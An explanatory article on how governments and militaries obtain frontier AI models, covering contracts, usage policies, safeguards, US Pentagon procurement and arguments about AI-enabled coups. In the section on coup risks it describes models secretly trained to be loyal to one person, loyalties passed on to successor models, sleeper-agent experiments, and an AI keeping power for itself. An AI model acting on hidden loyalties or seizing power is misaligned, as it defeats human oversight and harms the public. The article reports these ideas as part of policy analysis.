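# Government and military access to frontier AI: who gets the most capable systems, and on what terms

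## What does it mean for a government to have access to a frontier AI model?

Government agencies and armed forces use general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Private companies build most of the strongest models, so a ministry or army that wants one usually has to get it from a supplier. The supplier sets terms through a contract, a list of forbidden uses and technical limits, and has some say over who gets the newest system and when. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) quarreled over such terms.

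### Models, weights and servers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, so it can lose that status when better models appear. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and California's 2025 statute on frontier AI uses a fixed threshold. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the statute covers broadly trained, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

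A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running the model means using the weights in a long calculation to process a request. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves, without asking the developer.

Most customers never hold the model's weights. They send requests over a network to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Whoever controls the service can record requests, add filters, switch to a newer version of the model or close the account. Governments also buy this kind of access, with extra security. In 2024, Anthropic put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet into the Amazon Web Services marketplace for US intelligence agencies and into GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work (*Expanding access to Claude for government*).

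Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A government that downloads one has a copy that no supplier can switch off. That copy is probably less capable than the leading closed models, which the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put less than a year ahead of open-weight ones.

### Usage policies, safeguards and government versions

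A usage policy is a developer's written list of what customers may and may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, forbids fraud, weapons design and tracking people without their consent, among other things. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the customer or slow, limit or end the service.

Safeguards are technical measures. Some are refusals that the developer has trained into the model, and others are separate filters, often called classifiers, that block or flag requests and answers. A usage policy depends on the customer's good faith or fear of being caught, but a safeguard acts on the request whatever the customer intends. Safeguards can still fail. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* update describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past them about half the time when they had ten attempts.

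Developers adjust safeguards and use restrictions for selected customers. Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and it reserves the right to tailor its use restrictions by contract to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". A developer can go further and build a government version, a variant of its commercial model adapted for official users. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are available only to users who work in classified settings. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the launch on 5 June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can run in top secret environments.

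### Four limits, and what "unrestricted" can mean

When someone says that a government has, or wants, unrestricted AI, the missing restriction could be any of four.

Government access depends partly on the contract, which sets what the government may do with a model. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed terms with the Pentagon for classified work and published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", a very broad permission, although further clauses deal with surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract can also limit which offices may use a model. OpenAI says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement.

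Authorisation to use a model for a task does not guarantee that the model will do it. A model can refuse to help an analyst who has full legal authority because a document is classified, a problem Anthropic set out to reduce with Claude Gov. A model may also readily do what the contract forbids. Summarising private messages is the same task whether or not the agency had the right to collect them, so a filter that examines only the request has little basis for distinguishing permitted use from forbidden use.

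Access arrangements also differ in how much the developer can see and stop. OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, where it can run and update its own classifiers and check that nobody crosses its red lines, the uses it says it will not permit. It declines to put models on edge devices, which are hardware at the point of use, such as a computer aboard a vehicle or drone. But its 2026 principles for national security partnerships accept that in some highly sensitive settings its "visibility may appropriately be limited". With open weights, the developer cannot see how the model is used at all. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* highlights the finding that open weights also make misuse harder to prevent and trace.

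Timing is the remaining limit on access. A user who gets a model months before the public has an advantage even under ordinary rules, while a generous contract for an older model may be less useful than it seems. For example, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) limits the company's relaxed terms for foreign intelligence work to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its own risk scale. An agency with that exception could not apply it to a model in a higher tier.

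The four limits move separately, as a few cases show.

| Case | What became freer | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Contract: "all lawful purposes" | Refusals and filters; OpenAI's ability to monitor and stop use |
| Anthropic's Claude Gov, 2025 | Refusals: fewer for classified material | Who may use it: only people in classified settings |
| Anthropic's exceptions for foreign intelligence, 2024 | Contract: legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis | Bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber work |
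| UK testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024, as Anthropic describes it | Timing: access before release | Purpose: testing before deployment |
| Any open-weight model that a state downloads | Refusals, which the holder can train away; the developer's view of use | Timing: no earlier than anyone else |

A critic can point to the phrase "all lawful purposes" in the OpenAI agreement and call the access unrestricted, while OpenAI says the deal has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". Both could be right, because the critic is talking about the contract and OpenAI is talking mostly about safeguards and monitoring. The table's descriptions of the company deals come from the developers, and OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, so these descriptions warrant some caution.

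### The state's different users

"The government" is really a crowd of customers who run into different limits.

Civil agencies mostly want AI for the same work as an ordinary office. OpenAI (2024) gave the example of the US Agency for International Development, whose staff used ChatGPT to reduce their administrative load. Standard commercial terms suit this work well enough unless it involves decisions about individuals. Under Anthropic's general policy, a qualified person must review an AI recommendation to deny someone a public benefit before the agency acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. An agency may grant the benefit without that review where the law permits.

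Police forces face tighter rules because their work directly affects the liberty of people at home. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge or arrest people. It also bars facial recognition and predictive policing, but allows legal research. OpenAI's 2026 principles rule out automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or surveillance, but they do not rule out use in investigations, provided that a human exercises judgment and is accountable for the result. A detective might therefore be allowed to use OpenAI's models, but not Anthropic's, to suggest which suspect to look at next.

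Intelligence agencies need a model that runs on closed networks, works with documents that a standard model may refuse to discuss, and handles languages and dialects for which ordinary customers have little demand. Their core work is also close to what usage policies forbid. In 2024, Anthropic tried to separate the acceptable part by making exceptions for analysis to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and give early warning of military activity.

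Armed forces have the widest range of needs, many of them routine. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the US services used generative AI for jobs ranging from tech support to finding files, and that the Pentagon also wanted AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning and logistics. The less routine needs include targeting, fire control and battlefield management, all of which Anthropic's general policy prohibits. Soldiers may also need a model where the network is slow, jammed or absent. A copy on local hardware suits those conditions better than a distant server, but it makes it harder for the developer to see how people use the model.

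Public testing institutes examine models for dangerous abilities, and they most need time with a model before its release. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with its American counterpart. Institutes also have reason to ask for a model with some safeguards off, so they can find out what it could do if misused. This is a form of unrestricted access, but for measuring the model's abilities rather than for operational use.

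### From Project Maven to July 2025

Military use of commercial AI began before today's chatbots. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, and Google developed AI for it to analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence in Weapons, Surveillance* (2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract, as the news report *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* noted a week later.

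On 7 June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Although it gave up one military contract, Google said in the same statement that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the policy, keeping the ban on weapons but dropping the one on military and warfare uses. The Intercept revealed the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told the outlet that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.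 Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new wording put legality ahead of safety, since much military activity is lawful. It is unclear how much the old ban mattered in practice, because OpenAI had earlier declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

Anthropic announced its exceptions for foreign intelligence in June 2024. In October, OpenAI set out a formal review process for national security partnerships, on the same day the White House issued a memorandum on the subject. In November, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic joined with Amazon Web Services and the data analytics company Palantir to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. By the end of the year, OpenAI had agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on systems to counter drones (Information Age, *OpenAI to develop US military tech under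 new deal*). In February 2025, Google removed the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). xAI responded by launching a product line called Grok for Government. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the awards would support, but its announcement listed the platforms through which it was already giving staff access to generative models. One was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, which Google had left seven years earlier.

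## Why might state access to the most capable AI be dangerous, and why might withholding it be?

People who worry that state access to AI could lead to tyranny mostly have in mind models that could do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, not chatbots that sort a ministry's files. Others worry about a democracy lacking such models while its rivals have them, or while a private company has them and decides who else gets them.

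### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, clerks who will process arrests and workers who keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak or work slowly, and a ruler who expects that may never give the order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They mean systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which would be far more capable than the early Pentagon chatbots used for tech support and file searches. They expect any coup plotters to be heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects, and they consider established democracies at risk too.

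The most direct mechanism they describe is replacing an institution's staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. They worry about this most in armies, where drones and robots could take orders from a small group. Commanders will probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition with other armies could rush them, and a powerful head of state could push for systems that put his commands above the law. He might not need many of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Loyal AI in the civil service could also help a sitting government, more slowly and without robots, to watch, censor and target its opponents until elections mean little.

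A developer might also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve the law. If AI systems then do most of the work of building their successors, each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next, until an army buys a system that has it. Researchers have already planted hidden behaviour in proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. These experiments don't show whether such behaviour would get past a suspicious military tester, but Davidson and colleagues think detection could be very hard if the developer is far ahead of the tester.

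The remaining mechanism is exclusive access, in which a handful of people have a much better model than everyone else and ask it for weapon designs, hacking tools, propaganda or gaps in the constitution. It can begin innocently, when an official restricts the newest model on security grounds. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a corporate version, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system and start using it for their own ends. They do not need a large group of conspirators, any of whom might talk. In a fictional scenario by Davidson and colleagues, the US government centralises AI development in 2030 to protect national security, and the head of the project overthrows the president. Moving the strongest models from companies to the state would therefore not remove the danger if few people in the state could use them.

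In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders, whereas trained human soldiers are more likely to object. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, explains why a dictatorship that relies on AI might last. Strikes would have little effect if nobody needed the strikers' labour, and AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death.

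### Where the argument could fail

All this assumes very capable AI, which 80,000 Hours concedes may not arrive. AI might be only modestly better than people at persuasion or AI research, in which case no developer would pull far ahead. Voters, journalists and officials would also fight to keep the power they have, but only if they could tell what was going on, so exclusive access does the most harm when outsiders do not know about it.

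AI systems might also disobey the ruler who relies on them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) contends that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the secret police cannot threaten a program into confessing or complying. A would-be usurper who suspects this may not dare to attempt a coup. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI would give a ruler loyal forces, since that idea assumes someone has learned to make powerful AI reliably do what its controller wants. But it offers the public limited comfort, because the AI might thwart a coup by keeping the power for itself.

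When the authors posted a summary on the web forum LessWrong, one reader used their own hypothetical to argue that preventing human coups could do more harm than good. The argument assumes that rule by a small human group is a tenth as bad as rule by AI, and that a human takeover would end the reckless competition that makes an AI takeover likely. One reply was that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI with power while most people oppose him, so he cannot easily use people to keep it in check. The authors also said that some measures, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties, reduce both risks. The reader's conclusion depends heavily on a ratio nobody can measure, but the exchange shows that safeguards against coups need to be checked for their effect on control of the AI.

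Another reader worried about how politicians would react to the warning, since a leader who fears that opponents will use AI to seize power may appoint allies to supervise the laboratories or race harder against China.

### An illustration: reading everyone's messages

Surveillance is the easiest place to see how much labour AI could save. The volumes in this example are invented. Take a country of 340 million people, each of whom sends 50 messages a day, and let each message be 30 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token.)

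That makes 17 billion messages and 510 billion tokens a day. At $2 per million input tokens, a model could read them all for about $1 million a day, or some $370 million a year. At 10 seconds a message, human readers could do the same only if about 5.9 million of them worked eight hours every day. Even at an implausibly low $100 a day each, they would cost $590 million a day, and some of them would surely object or tell a journalist.

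The calculation leaves out most of what would make such a programme difficult. An agency would need legal access to the messages. It would then have to collect them from phone companies and messaging apps, some of which encrypt messages so that the company itself cannot read them. The price is also too low because it omits the instructions sent to the model with the messages and everything the model writes in response. A state might avoid some of these obstacles by using data it can already get. Amodei warns that AI could infer intimate details of citizens' lives from widely available information, an ability that current civil liberties law does not address.

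Accuracy is a harder problem. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. A 1 percent false alarm rate on the 17 billion messages would produce 170 million false alarms a day. Checking each for just 10 seconds would take about 59,000 full-time workers, before any further investigation. The state would therefore still need tens of thousands of people to cooperate.

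Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only for a given error rate, and error rates can fall. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, the same scan would produce about one false alarm alongside the ten threats. They give better reasons to doubt that surveillance will become that accurate. People change their slang, leave their phones at home and move to private chats, so a model trained on last month's behaviour misreads this month's. Local officials manipulate the figures that their superiors want to see. The abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), adds that frightened citizens reveal less, which leaves a repressive state with poorer data for training its AI.

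China's pandemic controls show what such errors can do. Health codes gave each person a colour that determined whether they could travel or even leave home. The system put people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest. Nationwide protests followed that November, and Beijing dropped many of the controls in December. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as evidence that false alarms cause a backlash rulers cannot ignore, although anger at lockdowns had many causes besides the software.

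Their account of Iran is less reassuring. Street cameras that detected women without the hijab did not stop women from defying the dress code or prevent mass protests in January 2026. The regime survived by shooting protesters, with help from foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Its survival depended on having enough armed men who were willing to shoot. Davidson and colleagues fear weapons that would remove that dependence. If machines did the shooting, a ruler could tolerate far more false alarms, and far more anger, than Anastasopoulos and Lian assume.

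They also accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and wants to find or identify him. A government planning to crush an opposition movement may know most of its leaders' names, so it could gain a lot from AI even if it could not pick unknown dissidents out of a population.

### Hacking, escalation and mistakes

Strong AI in government hands could do serious damage even if no one wanted to be a dictator.

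A model that finds software flaws can help a state break into networks both abroad and at home. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that its model Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and showed that frontier models could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. He gives no test results in the essay, and his company sells the model. But the Pentagon's behaviour lends his claim some support. It remained interested in Mythos even after excluding Anthropic as a supplier, according to a court filing covered by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Davidson and colleagues describe how coup plotters could use a stronger system to hack the army's autonomous weapons and take control of them. One of their readers pointed out that outsiders might do this too, by impersonating a trusted insider or secretly altering how the developer trains the model. Restricting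 a model to a few trusted people does little good if the computers it runs on are easy to break into.

The danger in war is that machines act faster than people can reconsider. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how ordinary competition could cause this. Each army sees that AI is faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, so it hands over more control, until operations become too complex for anyone to oversee properly. The paper argues that the world avoided nuclear war because people had enough control over the weapons, including the freedom to disobey, and asks whether military AI could allow similar disobedience. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical war that starts because nobody can disobey. Governments program escalation rules into fleets of millions of drones,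 then tighten the rules during negotiations to look tough, leading to rapid escalation.

The drone war is a story, so it doesn't show how likely such a war is, but there is better evidence for the pressure to hurry. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), Brianna Rosen quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a system does what its makers and users intend. Under this strategy, the Pentagon accepts some unreliability in order to move faster.

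Unreliable models can also get people killed even when humans are formally in charge. Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, says that armed forces in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran already use AI to support decisions and generate targets. An officer approving strikes from an AI-generated list may have little time to check each target. Rosen warns that neither law nor policy has dealt with the harm this could do to civilians. But she gives no error rates, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether the software causes more or fewer mistaken strikes than human analysts did.

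### The case for giving democratic states strong AI

Despite his warnings, Amodei accepts that the state has a legitimate and often existential interest in protecting its population. An elected government has a duty to defend its citizens, who can vote it out if it fails. If AI becomes as important to defence as he and the Pentagon expect, a government that goes without it is neglecting that duty. Most examples of how AI could help are mundane, such as earlier warning of an attack or getting supplies to the right place.

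Another argument against withholding AI is that if China's army adopts it whatever the United States does, American restraint shifts the advantage to China and leaves the amount of military AI in the world much the same. The Pentagon uses this reasoning in its strategy, which calls for speed to outpace China. Rosen reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentators took the Anthropic dispute as proof that China's fusion of civilian and military technology gives it an edge. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing in their remarks suggests that Beijing plans to hold back.

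The claim that rivals will not abstain is a forecast about negotiations that have barely begun, and it could come true because everyone acts on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country has a selfish reason to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, since a fully automated enemy would be more dangerous. That gives the two sides something to bargain over.

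The strongest reason to give states access is defence against hackers. Defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, and attackers are searching for the same flaws. A defender with a weaker model, or one that refuses to examine attack code, will find fewer of them. In October 2026, 17 former US security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, they warned that the company's exclusion could deprive the government of advanced AI while it competes with China, and gave Mythos's cyber abilities as an example. They blamed the Pentagon for this loss, not Anthropic, but the loss would be the same if the company had withheld the model.

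The last argument against withholding is that a developer that can refuse the state has power nobody voted to give it. It can also change its policy without asking anyone, as OpenAI did when it rewrote its ban on military uses in January 2024. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders within AI projects the greatest risk for hidden loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries, and keeping a model from the government leaves it with those leaders. 80,000 Hours notes that more government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

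However, a developer has less power than a government. Its customers, including the Pentagon, can go to a competitor, while citizens cannot choose another police force. A developer's refusal may delay a government or leave it with a somewhat worse system, but it rarely determines what the government does. This is partly why Rosen thinks contracts are a poor substitute for public rules.

Someone can support state access to AI and still oppose some uses of it. In a January 2026 essay summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei says that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He names four tools that autocracies could use against their own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic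 advisers. The exception is hard to apply because a drone swarm might also stop an invasion.

### Which premises can anyone test?

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish now with current models, but some depends on how governments will behave, which laboratory research can't settle.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| AI will obey its controller even when an order is unlawful | Those who fear loyal AI armies | Give models unlawful orders in realistic simulations |
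| Testers cannot find a planted loyalty | Those who fear hidden loyalties | Have one team plant a loyalty and another search for it |
| False alarms make mass surveillance unworkable | Those who doubt AI-powered repression | Measure errors on messages whose meaning is already known |
| Strong models help defenders more than attackers | Those who want early access for cyber defence | Compare how fast each side finds, fixes or exploits flaws |
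| Rivals will not abstain | Those who want faster military adoption | Propose limits that inspectors can verify, and see who agrees |
| Elected governments answer for how they use AI | Those who trust the state over companies | Check what courts and legislatures can see of actual use |

A good result today would not guarantee one for a much stronger model, so testers would have to repeat the first four with each generation.

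The two arguments also concern different limits on access. Cyber defenders need a strong model early, with fewer refusals, and a government could give them one without letting its police read private messages. The fear of concentrated power is mainly about models that only a few people can use and nobody outside can monitor. These demands conflict in classified work, where secrecy may be necessary for defence, but voters cannot punish a government for something they never hear about, and a court cannot rule on it unless someone brings a case.

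## How does a military buy a frontier model?

Before a soldier can use a frontier model at work, the Pentagon has to sign an agreement, settle who will run the model, approve its security and connect it to a military network. At each step, someone can add or remove a limit. The fullest public record of this process is American because a lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release some of its contracts.

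### Two kinds of agreement

The Pentagon can buy a chatbot much as it buys office software. Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases, steers agencies towards standard commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An AI developer's standard terms normally include its usage policy, so a buyer who accepts the terms also agrees to the policy.

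Agencies can also order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a shared catalogue run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government. The GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to it in August 2025, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported. State and local governments can also order from the catalogue.

The alternative is an "other transaction" agreement, a contract that falls outside most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for research and prototypes, partly to attract technology companies that would not accept the usual accounting rules and paperwork. The two sides can negotiate nearly every term, including who owns the results. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can buy the finished product without a second competition, as long as it held one to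 choose the company.

This saves time but removes some of the checks against favouritism. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that such agreements are ideal for sweetheart deals. By the Bulletin's count, nine AI companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the previous fiscal year, so choosing the wrong supplier could be expensive.

### What is in the 2025 agreements

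The July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for prototypes, the kind of work other transactions are meant for. The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, though the government had redacted large parts of them. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the unredacted parts.

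The companies agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and to advise the Pentagon. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon can give the developer datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The developer provides access to its best language models, comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and forecasts what later models will be able to do. Each company also sends engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis. Google agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief the military on how adversaries use the technology.

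The developers must also predict the risks of their own future models. The Pentagon says this is because the laboratories know what is coming and can help it avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence. The Pentagon needs the developers' help because nobody outside a laboratory can examine a model that the laboratory hasn't shared. But if the Pentagon hears about the risks only from the developers, it won't notice what they leave out, so independent testers would have to check the forecasts.

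Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks the contracts cast doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI have since defended, because both companies had already agreed to work on "autonomous systems". That phrase is too broad to prove much, since it could mean a drone that picks its own targets, a drone that delivers supplies, or a program that monitors a network for intruders.

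The parties have since amended the agreements, and the government has redacted its descriptions of the added work. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 lets the company's engineers work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but that may mean little, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements covering classified networks.

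One OpenAI document includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would mean weaker safeguards as well as a more generous contract. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), OpenAI says that the document was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. Even on that account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. There are also reasons to doubt the account, because The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, nothing marks the document as a draft, and a government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version. The lawyer took that back within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI did agree to an expanded version of the same amendment on 6 February, so the dispute is over whether the clause was still in it. The Intercept,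 however, has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Who runs the model

A developer can negotiate directly with the government and still depend on another company to run its model. Cloud services for civil agencies generally need accreditation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks cloud security, which is often slow. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the wait by offering their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. The arrangement is similar in classified work. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, the Pentagon can use secure clouds from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle instead of building its own.

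An integrator, which combines other companies' models with its own software and the customer's data, adds another layer between the developer and the military. Palantir does this with the Maven Smart System. Before the 2026 dispute, Claude was one of the few frontier models available in classified settings, and it got there largely through Maven. An officer using Claude this way works in Palantir's software, so Anthropic's terms apply to the officer only through Palantir's contract with the military.

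The developer may know little about how the military uses its model. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Military secrecy might have kept him from knowing even if Anthropic had supplied the model directly.

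The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from suppliers' proprietary systems to monitor how well they perform.

### Security approval and GenAI.mil

After a contract is signed, an official must grant an authorisation to operate, a formal decision to accept the security risk, before the model can run on a military network. The Pentagon also grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to how sensitive their data is. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data and covers sensitive information that is not public.

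GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal website for commercial AI models, operates at that level. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, more than eight months after the launch. It left out Claude because of its dispute with Anthropic.

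The military version of ChatGPT on the site is for unclassified documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can set up custom versions for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms.

AI can also get onto a military network without anyone buying it for the military. In October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor's personal AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) was on a Pentagon network. Accenture, the consulting company, issued a denial. Whatever happened, the terms the Pentagon negotiates with developers would not cover a tool that someone brought in privately.

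### Classified networks

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so requests from them cannot go to the servers that ordinary customers use. Someone has to install the weights of each new version of the model on computers inside the secure environment. This doesn't necessarily give the military control of the weights, because a cloud company can operate those computers on the developer's behalf.

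On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). A Pentagon official said that some of the companies had active contracts and that formal contracts with others were still to come. TechSpot pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model.

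On 27 October 2026, Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, ordered a review of how the Pentagon brings commercial AI and cloud services onto classified networks. MeriTalk reports that an advisory board will examine how suppliers obtain authorisation, network access and accounts, what facilities they need, and whether the purchasing rules suit this kind of service. The board will also consider a common authorisation, so that a supplier approved by one part of the department would not have to start again with another.

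The board must also examine how suppliers could access customer data on these networks. Its findings may affect how much a developer can learn about the military's use of its model. The study must start by 26 November and finish within 12 months, unless the board gets an extension.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Hegseth set the Pentagon's bargaining position in an AI strategy memorandum he signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) commits itself to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

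The memorandum is an order to Pentagon officials, so developers take on the term only if they sign a contract that includes it. Anthropic refused to sign without its red lines. Hegseth did not specify what "lawful" covers. It is also unclear whether "usage policy constraints" means only written rules or also the refusals trained into a model.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a procurement-law commentary, argues that "any lawful use" terms make the government responsible for managing risks that suppliers would otherwise share. For example, a developer that forbids the use of its model for targeting rules out one kind of accident in advance. If the Pentagon removes that ban, its own testers and lawyers have to decide whether the model is reliable enough for targeting. But Hegseth's memorandum also treats security authorisations, testing and contracting rules as potential "blockers". It creates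 a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which makes it easier for the Pentagon to skip the checks it would need to manage the added risk.

Hegseth also wants the newest models on military networks within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for independent testing. Suppliers' ability to meet that deadline is to be a primary criterion in future purchases.

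Another instruction is to build systems from replaceable parts, so that an outside company can add or swap a component without the main contractor's help. In a system like Maven, the Pentagon could then change the model and keep the rest. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department offers several models on GenAI.mil for a similar reason, to avoid depending on any one supplier.

### A similar clause for civil agencies

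GSA proposed comparable terms for the contracts it manages. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The supplier would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, so the rule would probably have affected separate filters more than refusals trained into the model.

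The draft also restricted human review of government data under "eyes off" procedures. These would have protected confidential information but made it harder for a developer to investigate misuse. An agency and a supplier could still agree on different licence terms for a particular order.

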